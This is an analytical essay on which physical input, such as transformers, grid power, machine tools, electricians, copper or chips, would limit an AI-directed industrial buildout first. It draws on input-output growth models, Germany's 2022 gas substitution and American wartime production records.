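# Which physical input would limit an AI-directed industrial buildout first

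## What it means for an input to bind first, and how to test it

An AI-directed buildout is a rapid expansion of a country's factories, power supply and materials production that AI systems plan and supervise, with humans doing the physical work at first. No country has carried one out, and the idea comes from research on what advanced AI would do to the physical economy. A company with a capable AI system can run as many copies of it as its computer chips allow, so design, engineering, scheduling and purchasing could become abundant fairly quickly. A new factory would still need electricity, a grid connection, steel, copper, machines, workers who know how to install them, and one to several years of construction. One of these requirements would be the first to stop output from rising.

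The scenario's three stages come from *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by the AI research organisation Forethought, which has limited confidence in its conclusions. In the first stage, AI-directed human labour, people still do the manual work, but AI guides them. For example, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch a task and correct it in real time, while other systems look for improvements across a factory or coordinate many crews on one project. Forethought guesses that physical output might rise about tenfold this way before human limits stop the growth. In the second stage, robot factories, AI-run machines replace human hands and build more machines. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines build a very wide range of structures. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, calls the last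 two stages autonomous replicators and atomically precise manufacturing.

The search for a first physical limit covers the stage when AI directs human labour and the transition from that stage to robot factories. These are considered together because the first large batch of robots must come from factories wired by human electricians and equipped by existing machines, so a shortage that delays ordinary factories also delays robot factories. The calculation changes under full automation, when robots and AI have replaced human workers in physical production, because skilled workers are no longer an input.

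How long skilled manual labor remains a possible limit depends on the tasks involved. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, from a series of essays on growth after human-level AI, breaks heavy industry jobs down into tasks. More than half of the work would either disappear in an automated economy or need no body, since it is mostly paperwork, data collection and coordination. Another 6% is operating vehicles and cranes, 8% is reading instruments and inspecting parts, and 33% needs movement and dexterity. AI could therefore take over much of the running of a plant early, but the work that needs movement and dexterity includes the installation and repair that new construction depends on.

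Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects scarcity at the start of such a boom. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories during the boom. Machine tools, the powered machines that cut or form metal parts, would be in short supply, and electricity generation would grow slowly.

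### Binding inputs, usable supply and the reference case

The binding input is the one whose shortage limits total output, so that more of any other input adds nothing. An input's share of total cost is a poor guide to whether it binds. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, yet one late component needed to bring power into the building can halt the whole project.

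Finding the binding input requires knowing each input's usable supply, which is the amount that reaches the buildout in time to be installed, after other buyers have taken theirs. This can be a small part of total production. In a hypothetical country, machine builders deliver new machines each year equal to 5% of the machines in use, and factories need 4% to replace worn-out ones. That leaves 1% a year for expansion, or 3% over three years. A plan to expand the stock of machines by 25% in those three years would have about an eighth of what it needs. Owners could stretch the supply by keeping old machines running or by importing. They could also reduce the need by adding shifts, since 25% more output does not always take 25% more machines.

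An input's supply ratio is its usable supply divided by the amount the buildout needs. For the machines in that country, the ratio is 0.12. The input with the lowest ratio binds first. An input with a ratio of 1 or more does not prevent the buildout from reaching its target.

The supply ratio depends on the target, so inputs such as electricity, copper and electricians can be compared only against the same target. The reference case is a 25% rise in a country's annual industrial output (what its factories, mines and utilities produce in a year) within three years, or about 7.7% a year. The 25% figure is a convention, chosen to make that comparison possible. If the lowest supply ratio in the reference case were 0.4, the country would achieve 40% of the target rise, and its output would increase by 10%.

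### The test, step by step

1. Fix the target and the deadline. "As much industry as possible" has no binding input, because nobody can say how much of anything it needs.
2. List what one unit of new output needs, both to build the plant and to run it. Keep inputs apart where different things limit them. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in*, for example, traces the American electricity bottleneck to the difficulty of connecting new data centres to the grid and denies that there is an energy shortage. A single entry called "power" would hide the difference.
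3. Estimate the usable supply of each input by the deadline. Start from present production, add stocks, imports and any new capacity that will be working in time, and subtract what other buyers will take.
4. Divide usable supply by total need to get each supply ratio.
5. Take the lowest ratio. That input binds, provided the ratio is below 1.
6. Relieve that input on paper and repeat the calculation, counting whatever the relief itself consumes.

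Steps 2 to 5 amount to one formula:

output = min over all inputs i of (usable supply of i ÷ need per unit of i)

Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) derives it from input-output tables, the official tables of what each industry buys from every other, and recommends it as a building block for more sophisticated models. Its one strong assumption is that inputs combine in fixed proportions. A factory that needs two transformers cannot run on one, however much extra copper it has.

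### An invented example

Suppose a country wants to build 100 new factories within 36 months. Every number in the table is invented. A megawatt (MW) is a thousandth of a gigawatt (GW). An electrician-year is one electrician working for one year, so 18,000 electrician-years is 6,000 electricians working for all three years.

| Input | Need per factory | Need for 100 factories | Usable supply | Supply ratio | Factories it allows |
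|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 50 MW | 5,000 MW | 4,000 MW | 0.80 | 80 |
| Large transformers | 2 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 45 |
| Machine tools | 400 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 0.75 | 75 |
| Electrician-years | 300 | 30,000 | 18,000 | 0.60 | 60 |
| Copper | 5,000 t | 500,000 t | 400,000 t | 0.80 | 80 |

Transformers bind first, so the country can build only 45 factories. Those factories use 2,250 MW of the available power and 225,000 tonnes of the copper. The remaining power and copper can't support more factories until more transformers arrive.

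Doubling the supply of transformers to 180, enough for 90 factories, raises output only to 60 factories, because electricians then run out. Of the 90 additional transformers, 30 go into factories and 60 sit unused. With 4,500 more electrician-years, the country reaches 75 factories and runs out of machine tools. Another 2,000 tools and 1,500 electrician-years take it to 80, where power and copper both bind, so adding only one of them would not raise output. None of the five inputs was sufficient for the original target, so fixing only the worst shortage would have added just 15 of the 55 missing factories.

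The result is sensitive to the list of needs. The invented factory draws 50 MW, but the biggest American battery plants draw 115 MW, and the first phase of Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's Arizona plant will draw 200 MW, according to Works in Progress. The same 4,000 MW would serve only 34 factories at 115 MW each, or 20 at 200 MW, and power would bind first in either case. The binding input changes from transformers to power at about 89 MW per factory, so if the true load were twice the assumed 50 MW, the test would identify the wrong bottleneck.

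A data centre campus in New Mexico went through a similar sequence in 2026, which Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstruct from regulatory filings in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Oracle planned to power the site with its own gas turbines, but the permits stalled. In April it withdrew the applications and filed for fuel cells, which emit far less nitrogen oxide. The switch solved the generator problem but exposed another, because fuel cells also use gas and all of it had to come through a single pipeline that had not been built. The state land office refused the pipeline a right of way, the federal regulator opened a full review, and Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast of first power to 2029. Oracle had told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

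The binding input can also change for a whole industry. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at a semiconductor trade forum in October 2026 described limits on American AI data centres that had spread from chips to power and the grid, construction speed, immature technologies and funding. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) ranks lenders' nervousness first among the limits. Money is not a physical input and is not in the table, but it determines who gets the transformers and can stop a project before any physical limit does. A claim about the binding input therefore needs a date as well as a target.

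### Where the test goes wrong

People who apply the test informally tend to make one of five mistakes. They assume the input with the longest lead time binds first, count announced capacity, forget that inputs depend on one another, ignore substitution and price responses, or leave out the time horizon.

Lead time, the time from ordering an item to receiving it, attracts attention because buyers feel it directly. Americans who order a large transformer today can wait as long as five years, up from 24 to 30 months before 2020, according to figures relayed by Tom's Hardware. A new order could therefore arrive too late for a three-year programme, but the usable supply is the number of transformers already due for delivery within those three years, which can't be inferred from lead time alone. All 90 transformers in the invented example could come from orders placed two years ago. An item with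 a six-month lead time can still bind if its makers produce little of it and other buyers take most of that.

Data centre developers who had locked in contracts for power and equipment were bringing capacity online rapidly in early 2026, according to a market report summarised in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). This suggests that ordering early helps a company, but it is weaker evidence for a country. An early order moves one developer up the queue but adds nothing to the national total unless the manufacturer expands in response. For a national buildout, the relevant number is therefore how much manufacturers can deliver each year.

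Announced capacity can mislead on both sides of the ratio. Sightline Climate (2026), whose report Axios used, counted at least 16 GW of data centres due to open in 2026 and found about 5 GW under construction. The other 11 GW or so had only been announced, although such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was late. Figures like these led to headlines that half of American data centres were being delayed or cancelled, which Knuhtsen and colleagues reject. They argue that most of the missing capacity was never going to open in 2026, and that Sightline also missed much of the real construction, since the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW in the United States. Their own forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America had changed by about 1% in six months. They work for SemiAnalysis,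 a research firm that sells this forecast, which is a reason to discount their argument somewhat. The two firms disagree about how much is being built, but neither treats announced capacity as built. Equipment on order, a signed grid agreement and visible work on the site are better evidence of usable supply.

The same error in estimating needs makes an input look scarcer than it is. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large new users for more than 410 GW, when the state's record demand was about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 GW of the requests as phantom projects. Using 410 GW as the denominator would therefore make the supply ratio for Texan electricity far too low. The remaining 100 GW or so is still larger than the existing peak, so a shortage remains even after the phantom projects are excluded.

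Interdependence is easier to overlook, because the table lists the five inputs separately. Making transformers takes copper, electricity, and electricians to wire the plants. Suppose that doubling the supply of transformers in the invented example took 3,000 electrician-years for building new transformer plants. That would leave 15,000 electrician-years for the factories, enough for 50, so relieving the bottleneck would add five factories instead of the fifteen predicted by the simple calculation. Economy-wide models such as the one in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* account for this by solving for all sectors at once, so that each sector's growth depends on its own capacity and on the other growing sectors' demand for its output.

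### Substitution, prices and time

Buyers often substitute one input for another, which the fixed-proportions formula does not allow for. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* recounts that when the AI company xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented mobile gas generators, because getting power soon mattered more than its price. On-site generation has since spread. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, track 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generating equipment. A grid connection with a very low supply ratio may therefore not bind if generators and gas can replace it.

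How much a shortage of one input reduces output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace that input with others. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports before it cut them off in 2022, and industry leaders predicted ruin. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, explain why the damage was smaller. Their simplest model has one output, made from gas and all other inputs, with gas accounting for about 1% of spending. If the elasticity is zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, and a 20% cut in gas reduces output by 20%. At an elasticity of 0.05, which is still very low, output falls by 2.7%. At an elasticity of 1, which they consider unrealistically high, it falls by 0.2%.

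This result seems to weaken the idea of a binding input less when the shortage is large. If the transformers in the invented example also make up 1% of costs, the same formula, with a 55% shortfall and an elasticity of 0.05, gives about 57 factories, compared with 45 under fixed proportions. The country is still 43 factories short. Slight flexibility nearly cancels a small shortage but only softens a large one. A supply ratio of 0.9 may therefore be harmless in practice, but a ratio of 0.4 deserves to be taken seriously even by people who believe in substitution.

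Moll and colleagues had forecast a loss of 1–3% before the cut-off, and what happened in Germany mostly supports them, though they were assessing their own forecast. Gas consumption fell by about 20%, and by 26% in industry. Energy-intensive producers such as chemical and glass makers cut output by up to 20%, yet industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. Firms bought gas from other countries, changed fuels and imported gas-intensive products such as ammonia instead of making them. Plant managers who said their process could not run without gas were often right, but the economy could adjust in ways a single plant could not, because customers could turn to other plants and other products.

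A buildout would have some of those options. A planner could start with the kinds of factory that need the least of the scarce input. If each factory could run on half the usual number of transformers, the invented country could equip 90 factories with the 90 it has, and electricians would bind at 60, just as if it had doubled the transformer supply. Abundant AI engineering ought to help with such redesign. Imports are a less reliable option, since Germany was replacing one supplier when others had gas to sell, whereas a country in a buildout may be competing for equipment that is scarce everywhere. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, accepts that the forecast was right but adds that such predictions assume governments leave price signals and incentives in place. A government that capped the price of transformers and allocated them by decree would lose some of the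 benefit of substitution.

Prices also help identify the binding input. In the models Moll and colleagues use, a shortage makes a hard-to-replace input so expensive that its share of total spending jumps. They estimate that if gas imports fell by 30% and their share of German spending quadrupled, from 1.2% to 4.8%, the loss would be about 1% of national spending. A loss of 10% or more would imply a far larger jump in that share, and anyone predicting such a loss should be able to say whether the jump is believable. For equipment that manufacturers sell by waiting list, the price may understate the shortage, and a growing queue is the better sign.

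Fixed proportions describe the short run better than the long run, because during a shortage of a few weeks a firm has to work with its existing machines and methods. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) models the short run with firms unable to change technology and losses cascading to the goods that use the missing input, and the long run as a gradual relaxing of those constraints. Fixed proportions can be too strict even in the short run. *In and out of lockdown* (2021), which models the economy during the pandemic, points out that under pure fixed proportions an industry halts as soon as it runs out of any input, even a negligible one. It compares five rules for handling shortages, and the intermediate ones separate critical inputs, whose absence stops production, from inputs that a firm can do without for a while. The list of needs in step 2 should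 include only critical inputs and leave out things like office furniture, which a factory can run without.

Substitution gets easier with more time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Moll and colleagues give the example of a glass furnace, which nobody can switch from gas to oil overnight but which at least one German firm did convert. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) finds very little short-run substitution in the United States between energy and the combination of capital and labour. But energy-saving technology advanced rapidly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and substitution was significant over the long run.

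Supply also depends on the time horizon. New capacity has a construction lag, the time between spending resources on it and getting output from it. A power plant that takes four years to build contributes nothing to a three-year target, while taking electricians and copper from projects that could have met the deadline. With a six-year target, the same plant would provide its full output for the last two years. The reference case's three years fall between the short run and the long run. Firms have time to change fuels, redesign some equipment and train some workers, but an American buyer who ordered a large transformer at the start and faced the longest of today's waits would receive it two years after the deadline.

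## What economy-wide models find slowest to expand

Input-output tables can extend the test from a short list of inputs to a whole economy. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the US tables in a 2026 series of essays to estimate how fast industry could expand under full automation. The reference case precedes full automation, but his results are still relevant because a steel mill or power plant needs much the same equipment whether people or AI run it.

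Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief himself used this method to project American steel requirements for 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners then adopted the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise.

### How fast an economy could copy itself

An input-output table lists what an industry uses up in a year. For steel, that includes ore, coal and electricity, but not the steel mill. Growth depends on building more mills, so Binder (2026), in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds two more sets of figures. One gives the equipment and structures an industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year, and the other gives how fast they wear out. The output of each good then has to cover four uses:

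output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

For all industries at once, with trade left out, this becomes

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x is the list of every industry's output and c is household consumption. The tables A, D and B hold the inputs, the replacement and the installed capital that each dollar of output requires. If people consumed nothing and reinvested everything, all industries could grow together at a single rate g, where

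gBx = (I − A − D)x

and I is the identity matrix. Only one mix of industries solves this equation with every output positive, and its g is the maximum growth rate, which economists name after John von Neumann.

Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of annual output uses up 40 cents of the product, wears out 10 cents of capital and requires a dollar of capital in place. The remaining 50 cents becomes new capital, so the growth rate g is 0.5 a year and output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 years. Doubling the capital requirement while keeping the other figures the same would halve g.

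Binder solves the full version with 2017 data for 398 American industries. If labour were free, g would be 0.61 a year and output would double in 1.1 years. He then adds robots and computer chips as capital that the economy must also produce. His central case assumes a $30,000 robot body that works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers, and a server with eight AI chips that does the cognitive work of about 130. This lowers g only to 0.56, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, output would still double in 2.1 years. Forethought separately estimated that robot factories would take about a year to reproduce themselves.

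The number of hours factories run affects growth more than the price of robots does, unless that price is far above the central estimate. Most factories stand idle for much of the week. If every plant ran around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance, the growth rate would be 0.79 a year and the doubling time under 11 months. Costlier mining and construction delays lower the rate to 0.59. Letting people consume part of the output, at a share Binder takes from a standard model of saving, lowers it further to 0.32, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

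In the economy that grows at the maximum rate, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States today. Primary metals rise from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, because prices would shift as the economy changed, but the direction is clear enough. A country trying to grow this fast would first have to build up the industries that make equipment.

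### The first doubling

The simplest way to include that start-up period is to imagine a new automated sector growing inside the existing economy. Let Y be the existing economy's annual output, which stays constant, and let investors put a share s of it into the new sector every year. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K then follows

dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, the sector has capital of K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1) after t years. If a unit of annual output takes k units of capital, the new sector produces K/k a year. Total output has doubled when K/k equals Y, which happens at

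T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

American investment in physical capital, including housing, is about 13% of GDP, which Binder treats as a rough upper bound for s. The times below use k = 3, an illustrative value.

| Growth rate g (per year) | Share invested s | Years to first doubling T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 6.9 |

Binder's own figures are about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%. Halving the investment delays the doubling by little more than a year, since a sector that starts half as large needs roughly one more doubling to catch up. Halving the growth rate adds more than twice as much time. The formula can't show which input would be the limit because it treats all capital as interchangeable, whereas money diverted from restaurants can't buy lathes that haven't been made.

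Binder's larger model therefore divides the American economy into 71 sectors. At every moment, a planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No sector can produce more than its installed capital allows. Its output must first cover the needs of other sectors, the replacement of worn-out capital, and consumption at today's level, and only what remains can go to expansion. Net exports stay fixed. The planner's goal is to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible. The choice of goal makes little difference over a long enough period, because a planner who ultimately wanted shoes or electricity would still do best by building up the capital-goods industries first.

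Machinery and primary metals double within months in this model. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities (mainly electricity, with gas and water supply) take the longest. Binder treats the growth of utilities as the best single proxy for the size of the economy, since everything needs energy. In all three of his scenarios, the later doublings come much faster than the first.

| Utilities output compared with today | Free labour, current hours | Robots at a price, current hours | Robots at a price, round the clock |
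|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Utilities are slow to expand partly because they are already large. Doubling the machinery sector means adding output worth about 1% of today's total, and the whole economy can supply resources for it. The energy sector is much bigger, so the rest of the economy can contribute less for each percentage point of growth. Power also needs an unusually large amount of capital. In the United States, each dollar of annual electricity output requires about $7.60 of plant and equipment, compared with $1 in the single-product example.

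Round-the-clock operation brings the first doubling forward by almost two years. Most of that gain probably comes from longer hours at the builders and factories that supply utilities, because in Binder's figures utilities already run about 140 of the 168 hours in a week, while construction works 40. In the AI-directed stage, the extra shifts would need human workers, so a country could get only part of the gain until it had robots to staff them.

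### Construction lags, saving and depletion

These results assume that new capital works as soon as someone pays for it. Binder then adds the same construction lag to every sector and limits the share of output that the economy reinvests. The table shows how many years utilities take to double with all plants running around the clock.

| Limit on reinvestment | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
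|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

A half-year lag delays the doubling by 1.7 years because the planner has to build machine shops before mills, and mills before power plants, and the lag applies at each round. Binder thinks 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for an economy with robot construction crews, though most factories today take one to two years to build. The average lag is about half the building time, because materials keep arriving until just before the plant opens. A uniform lag probably makes electricity look faster to expand than it is, since it gives a power station the same delay as a machine shop.

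Saving matters less, at least above a certain level. Capping reinvestment at half of output delays the buildout by only about ten weeks. Above roughly 70%, more saving has no effect, because the economy can't build capital-goods factories any faster. Scrapping existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the value. Most existing capital is already producing things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for making factories.

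Metal depletion would barely slow an economy that keeps doubling. Binder finds that if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much capital per tonne, the maximum growth rate with round-the-clock operation would fall from 0.79 to 0.78. Copper has the most serious depletion problem of the bulk metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take roughly as much again. Miners would have to move from ore with 0.5% copper to ore with about 0.37%, which would raise capital per tonne by about 40%. Such increases have little effect on the economy because, as Binder notes, mining makes up only about 1% of output. A near-term copper shortage is a separate problem that depends on how quickly new mines and refineries open.

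Oil would also limit the buildout, but later than the limit in the reference case. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable. Building a second capital stock the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion, so a fivefold expansion isn't possible with today's methods. A country could replace fossil fuels, but that would slow growth because solar panels and nuclear plants need more capital. With projected 2030 costs, the maximum growth rate is 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar with four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too high, because Binder has agreed with a critic that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply.

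### From the slowest sector to the binding input

A faster-growing input can still bind before electricity does, because a doubling time measures only how fast supply can grow, while a supply ratio also depends on how much the buildout needs. Suppose a plan requires 25% more electricity and four times as many machine tools a year. After three years, electricity supply is up by 20% and machine-tool production has tripled. The country then has 80% of the extra electricity it needs but only two-thirds of the extra machine tools, so machine tools bind even though their production grew far faster.

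In Binder's model, machinery doubles quickly partly because the planner needs so much more of it, while utilities start closer to the size that rapid growth requires. Binder describes energy as the slowest of the critical sectors, but he says the binding constraint is rebuilding the economy around capital goods, which are only a small part of what Americans now produce. The saving result supports him, since extra money stops helping when the capital-goods industries can't expand any faster.

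The reference case also requires much less than a doubling. Binder doesn't report when utilities reach 25% growth, but the three doublings in each scenario fit a steadily rising growth rate. On that path, a 25% rise takes about 2.3 years with current working hours and about one year with round-the-clock operation. A half-year construction lag raises the round-the-clock estimate to about two years, and a one-year lag raises it to slightly over three. These rough interpolations assume that robots do all the work. Still, they give little reason to expect industrial capacity alone to keep electricity far below the reference case. A serious shortage would have to come from something the model leaves out, such as permits, grid connections or a particular kind of equipment.

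The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* provides a more direct test by calculating each sector's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. One divided by the payback time is the fastest the economy could grow if that sector were the only limit.

| Sector | Growth limit with today's fuels (per year) | Growth limit with solar power (per year) |
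|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 9.0 | 88.6 |
| Electric power generation | 12.3 | 0.64 |
| Machine tool manufacturing | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| Computing | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | 1.15 | 0.48 |

Energy has the tightest limit in both columns, but it matters far more with solar panels than with today's fuels. With today's fuels, even oil and gas could support growth almost eight times faster than the whole economy manages. No single sector comes close to limiting growth alone, and the economy's rate reflects the combined weight of all of them. Making energy free would raise growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5, and machine tools and steel would then have the tightest limits. (The whole-economy rate is higher here than in Part 1 because Binder has removed offices and other capital that exists only for human workers.) If the country ran on solar panels,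 power generation would come close to setting the growth rate by itself. The case for electricity as the main constraint therefore depends heavily on which power plants the country builds. It also assumes an economy that keeps growing at its maximum rate, and a country starting from today's stock of equipment could hit some other limit first.

A more basic weakness is that the sectors are broad. The 71-sector tables put transformers in the same industry as batteries and household appliances, so the model treats spare capacity in a washing-machine factory as capacity to make transformers. The 398-industry version separates more products, but official figures on capital cover only about 70 broad industries, so each detailed industry is assigned the capital needs of the broad industry it belongs to. A severe shortage of one narrow product might not show up in either version.

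In his more detailed work on construction lags, Binder counts how long a factory takes to make an item and ignores the queue of earlier orders. He therefore gives a power transformer a lag of three months, even though buyers wait for years. Ignoring the queue makes sense for the long run, because the queue would shrink once manufacturers had built enough capacity. But in a three-year buildout, the buyers ahead in the queue take a large part of the usable supply.

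Full automation also removes skilled labour as a constraint, though it might be the first input to bind in the AI-directed stage. Binder argues that a few tasks machines can't do would matter less than people expect. If humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This argument works as a long-run average but is much weaker for electricians' work in the first three years, because an accountant who loses their job can't wire a substation a month later.

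### Whether advanced chips would bind

The most developed dispute about a shortage of one specific input concerns semiconductors. A reader who commented on Part 1 had long assumed that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips would plausibly be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and that doubling chip production every year with current technology might be hard. The reader thought a fairly fast industrial expansion would probably happen anyway, but wanted someone to analyse the question properly.

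Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that Part 1 describes an economy already arranged for growth. He argued that chips would be a small part of that economy's capital even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long production times. He was also sceptical that chips would hold back the transition to that economy, but he hadn't looked in detail and conceded that a larger sector might hide a shortage. If AI needs a thousand times more computing than he assumed, he thought growth could slow considerably, though he expected falling costs to solve that before long.

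The reader wasn't persuaded, and thought everything depended on whether a huge increase in spending could speed up a very complex industry with long lead times. Chips, the reader added, might limit the buildout at the fourth doubling even if they didn't at the first. Another commenter suggested separating the most advanced chips from the rest. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits, and production of these machines might be hard to expand. Production of older kinds of chip should be much easier to expand.

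*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives two reasons for the more pessimistic view. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines. Manufacturers also have to learn which of thousands of process steps cause defects, and even a perfect analyst would need data from real production runs. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt instead identify a shortage of skilled people as the limit. They think manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations of cumulative computing by 2034, but still consider a significant expansion plausible. The shortage would matter while humans ran the chip plants, but Binder assumes full automation, which would remove it.

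In Binder's central estimate, one eight-chip server can control about 30 robots around the clock. At that rate, the 20 million robots that his transition model reaches in about four years would need roughly 670,000 servers, or a little over 5 million chips. But plausible estimates of how much computing matches a human brain span four orders of magnitude. At the high end, the same robots would need more than 500 million chips.

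Chips make up a small share of total capital, but an input's cost is a poor guide to whether it will limit expansion. Binder's better argument is that the economy could expand chipmaking in advance, though the two sides dispute whether it could do so within a few years. He seems to have become more cautious. In the fourth part of the series, he accepts that chips, robots and vehicles, with their long supply chains, could plausibly be more constraining than energy or bulk materials. For the reference case, advanced chips are a less likely first limit, since people still do the physical work and a 25% rise doesn't require millions of new robots. Chips could easily limit the later move to robot factories.

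### Different production methods and different countries

Binder's early results assume 2017 production methods, which he considers too conservative. Those methods suit an economy where labour is expensive and capital grows slowly. With robots and computing doing a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage, companies would use more labour and fewer specialised machines. They wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs, and they would build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years would spend nearly all its life in an economy far larger than the one it was built for.

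Old records already contain some production methods better suited to fast growth. American industry has spent seven decades replacing workers with machinery. Each dollar of output now requires more capital, so the maximum growth rate has more than halved over that time. When labour is almost free, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and less machinery could be the better design. Binder lets a model choose among production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for the 97 industries whose products he can compare across those years. Combining the various changes, he estimates a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

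Faster growth makes construction time more important. If capital could reproduce itself at a rate r without delay, a construction lag of L years would reduce the growth rate g to the solution of

g = r × e^(−gL)

With a half-year lag, growth is 0.70 a year when r is 1 and only 1.13 when r doubles to 2. An economy that improved all its factories but still took six months to build them would lose much of the benefit. For the first few years, the new methods also depend on old equipment, because existing machine shops have to make the first of the simpler machines.

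All these estimates assume that machines can do the work. Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), a podcast interview with Binder about the series, commented that the analyses show such an expansion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, and Binder partly agrees. Part 1 describes economists' usual forecasts of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen, and accepts that the economists may be right. The models can show that a shortage of steel or ore wouldn't prevent rapid growth under their assumptions, but not that investors, governments and robot makers would make those assumptions true.

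Binder repeats the basic calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables and assuming free labour. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data are unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. He couldn't find reliable data for China, but guesses that its rate would be somewhat higher because Chinese production uses more labour relative to capital. That guess is about the maximum rate, while growth in the first few years depends on how much machinery, metal and power a country already makes. There is no Chinese transition estimate to compare with the 2.4 to 4.3 years that American utilities take to double.

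## What ran short first in wartime production drives

Broad economic models can miss a shortage of a single product, so this section looks at what ran short when a country expanded production as fast as it could. The best-documented case is the United States, which began to rearm after France fell in June 1940 and entered the war in December 1941. Its munitions output rose from $500 million a month in 1940 to more than $5 billion a month in 1944.

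The scarcest input changed several times. The War Production Board, which directed American industry from January 1942, reported in *War Production in 1944* (1945) that factory construction and machine tools ran short first. As the new plants received tools, they could use more metal than the mills could supply. Once metal supply improved, components such as bearings, valves and small motors ran short. By 1944 labour was the only really tight resource.

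### Machine tools

Every new arms plant needed machine tools before it could produce anything, and the industry that made these tools was small. The official who ran the priority system for tools found that his colleagues wanted new plants but didn't realise the buildings would be worthless without tools, according to American Machinist, the trade magazine he had once published.

Most toolmakers resisted expansion at first. TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* reported that by the end of 1940 they had added 30% to their floor space but had about a year's worth of unfilled orders. Their workforce then grew from 43,000 to 110,000 in two years. For 1942 the government asked them for $166 million of tools a month, or about $2 billion over the year, according to TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. They produced $1.3 billion, about 65% of the request.

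The tool figures in the table come from *Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The munitions figures come from the War Production Board, as reported in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996).

| Year | Machine tool output | Munitions output (1943 unit costs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $200 million | – |
| 1940 | $440 million | $2.8 billion |
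| 1941 | $775 million | $8.5 billion |
| 1942 | $1,300 million | $31.6 billion |
| 1943 | $1,200 million | $56.4 billion |
| 1944 | $497 million | $61.3 billion |
| 1945 | $423 million | – |

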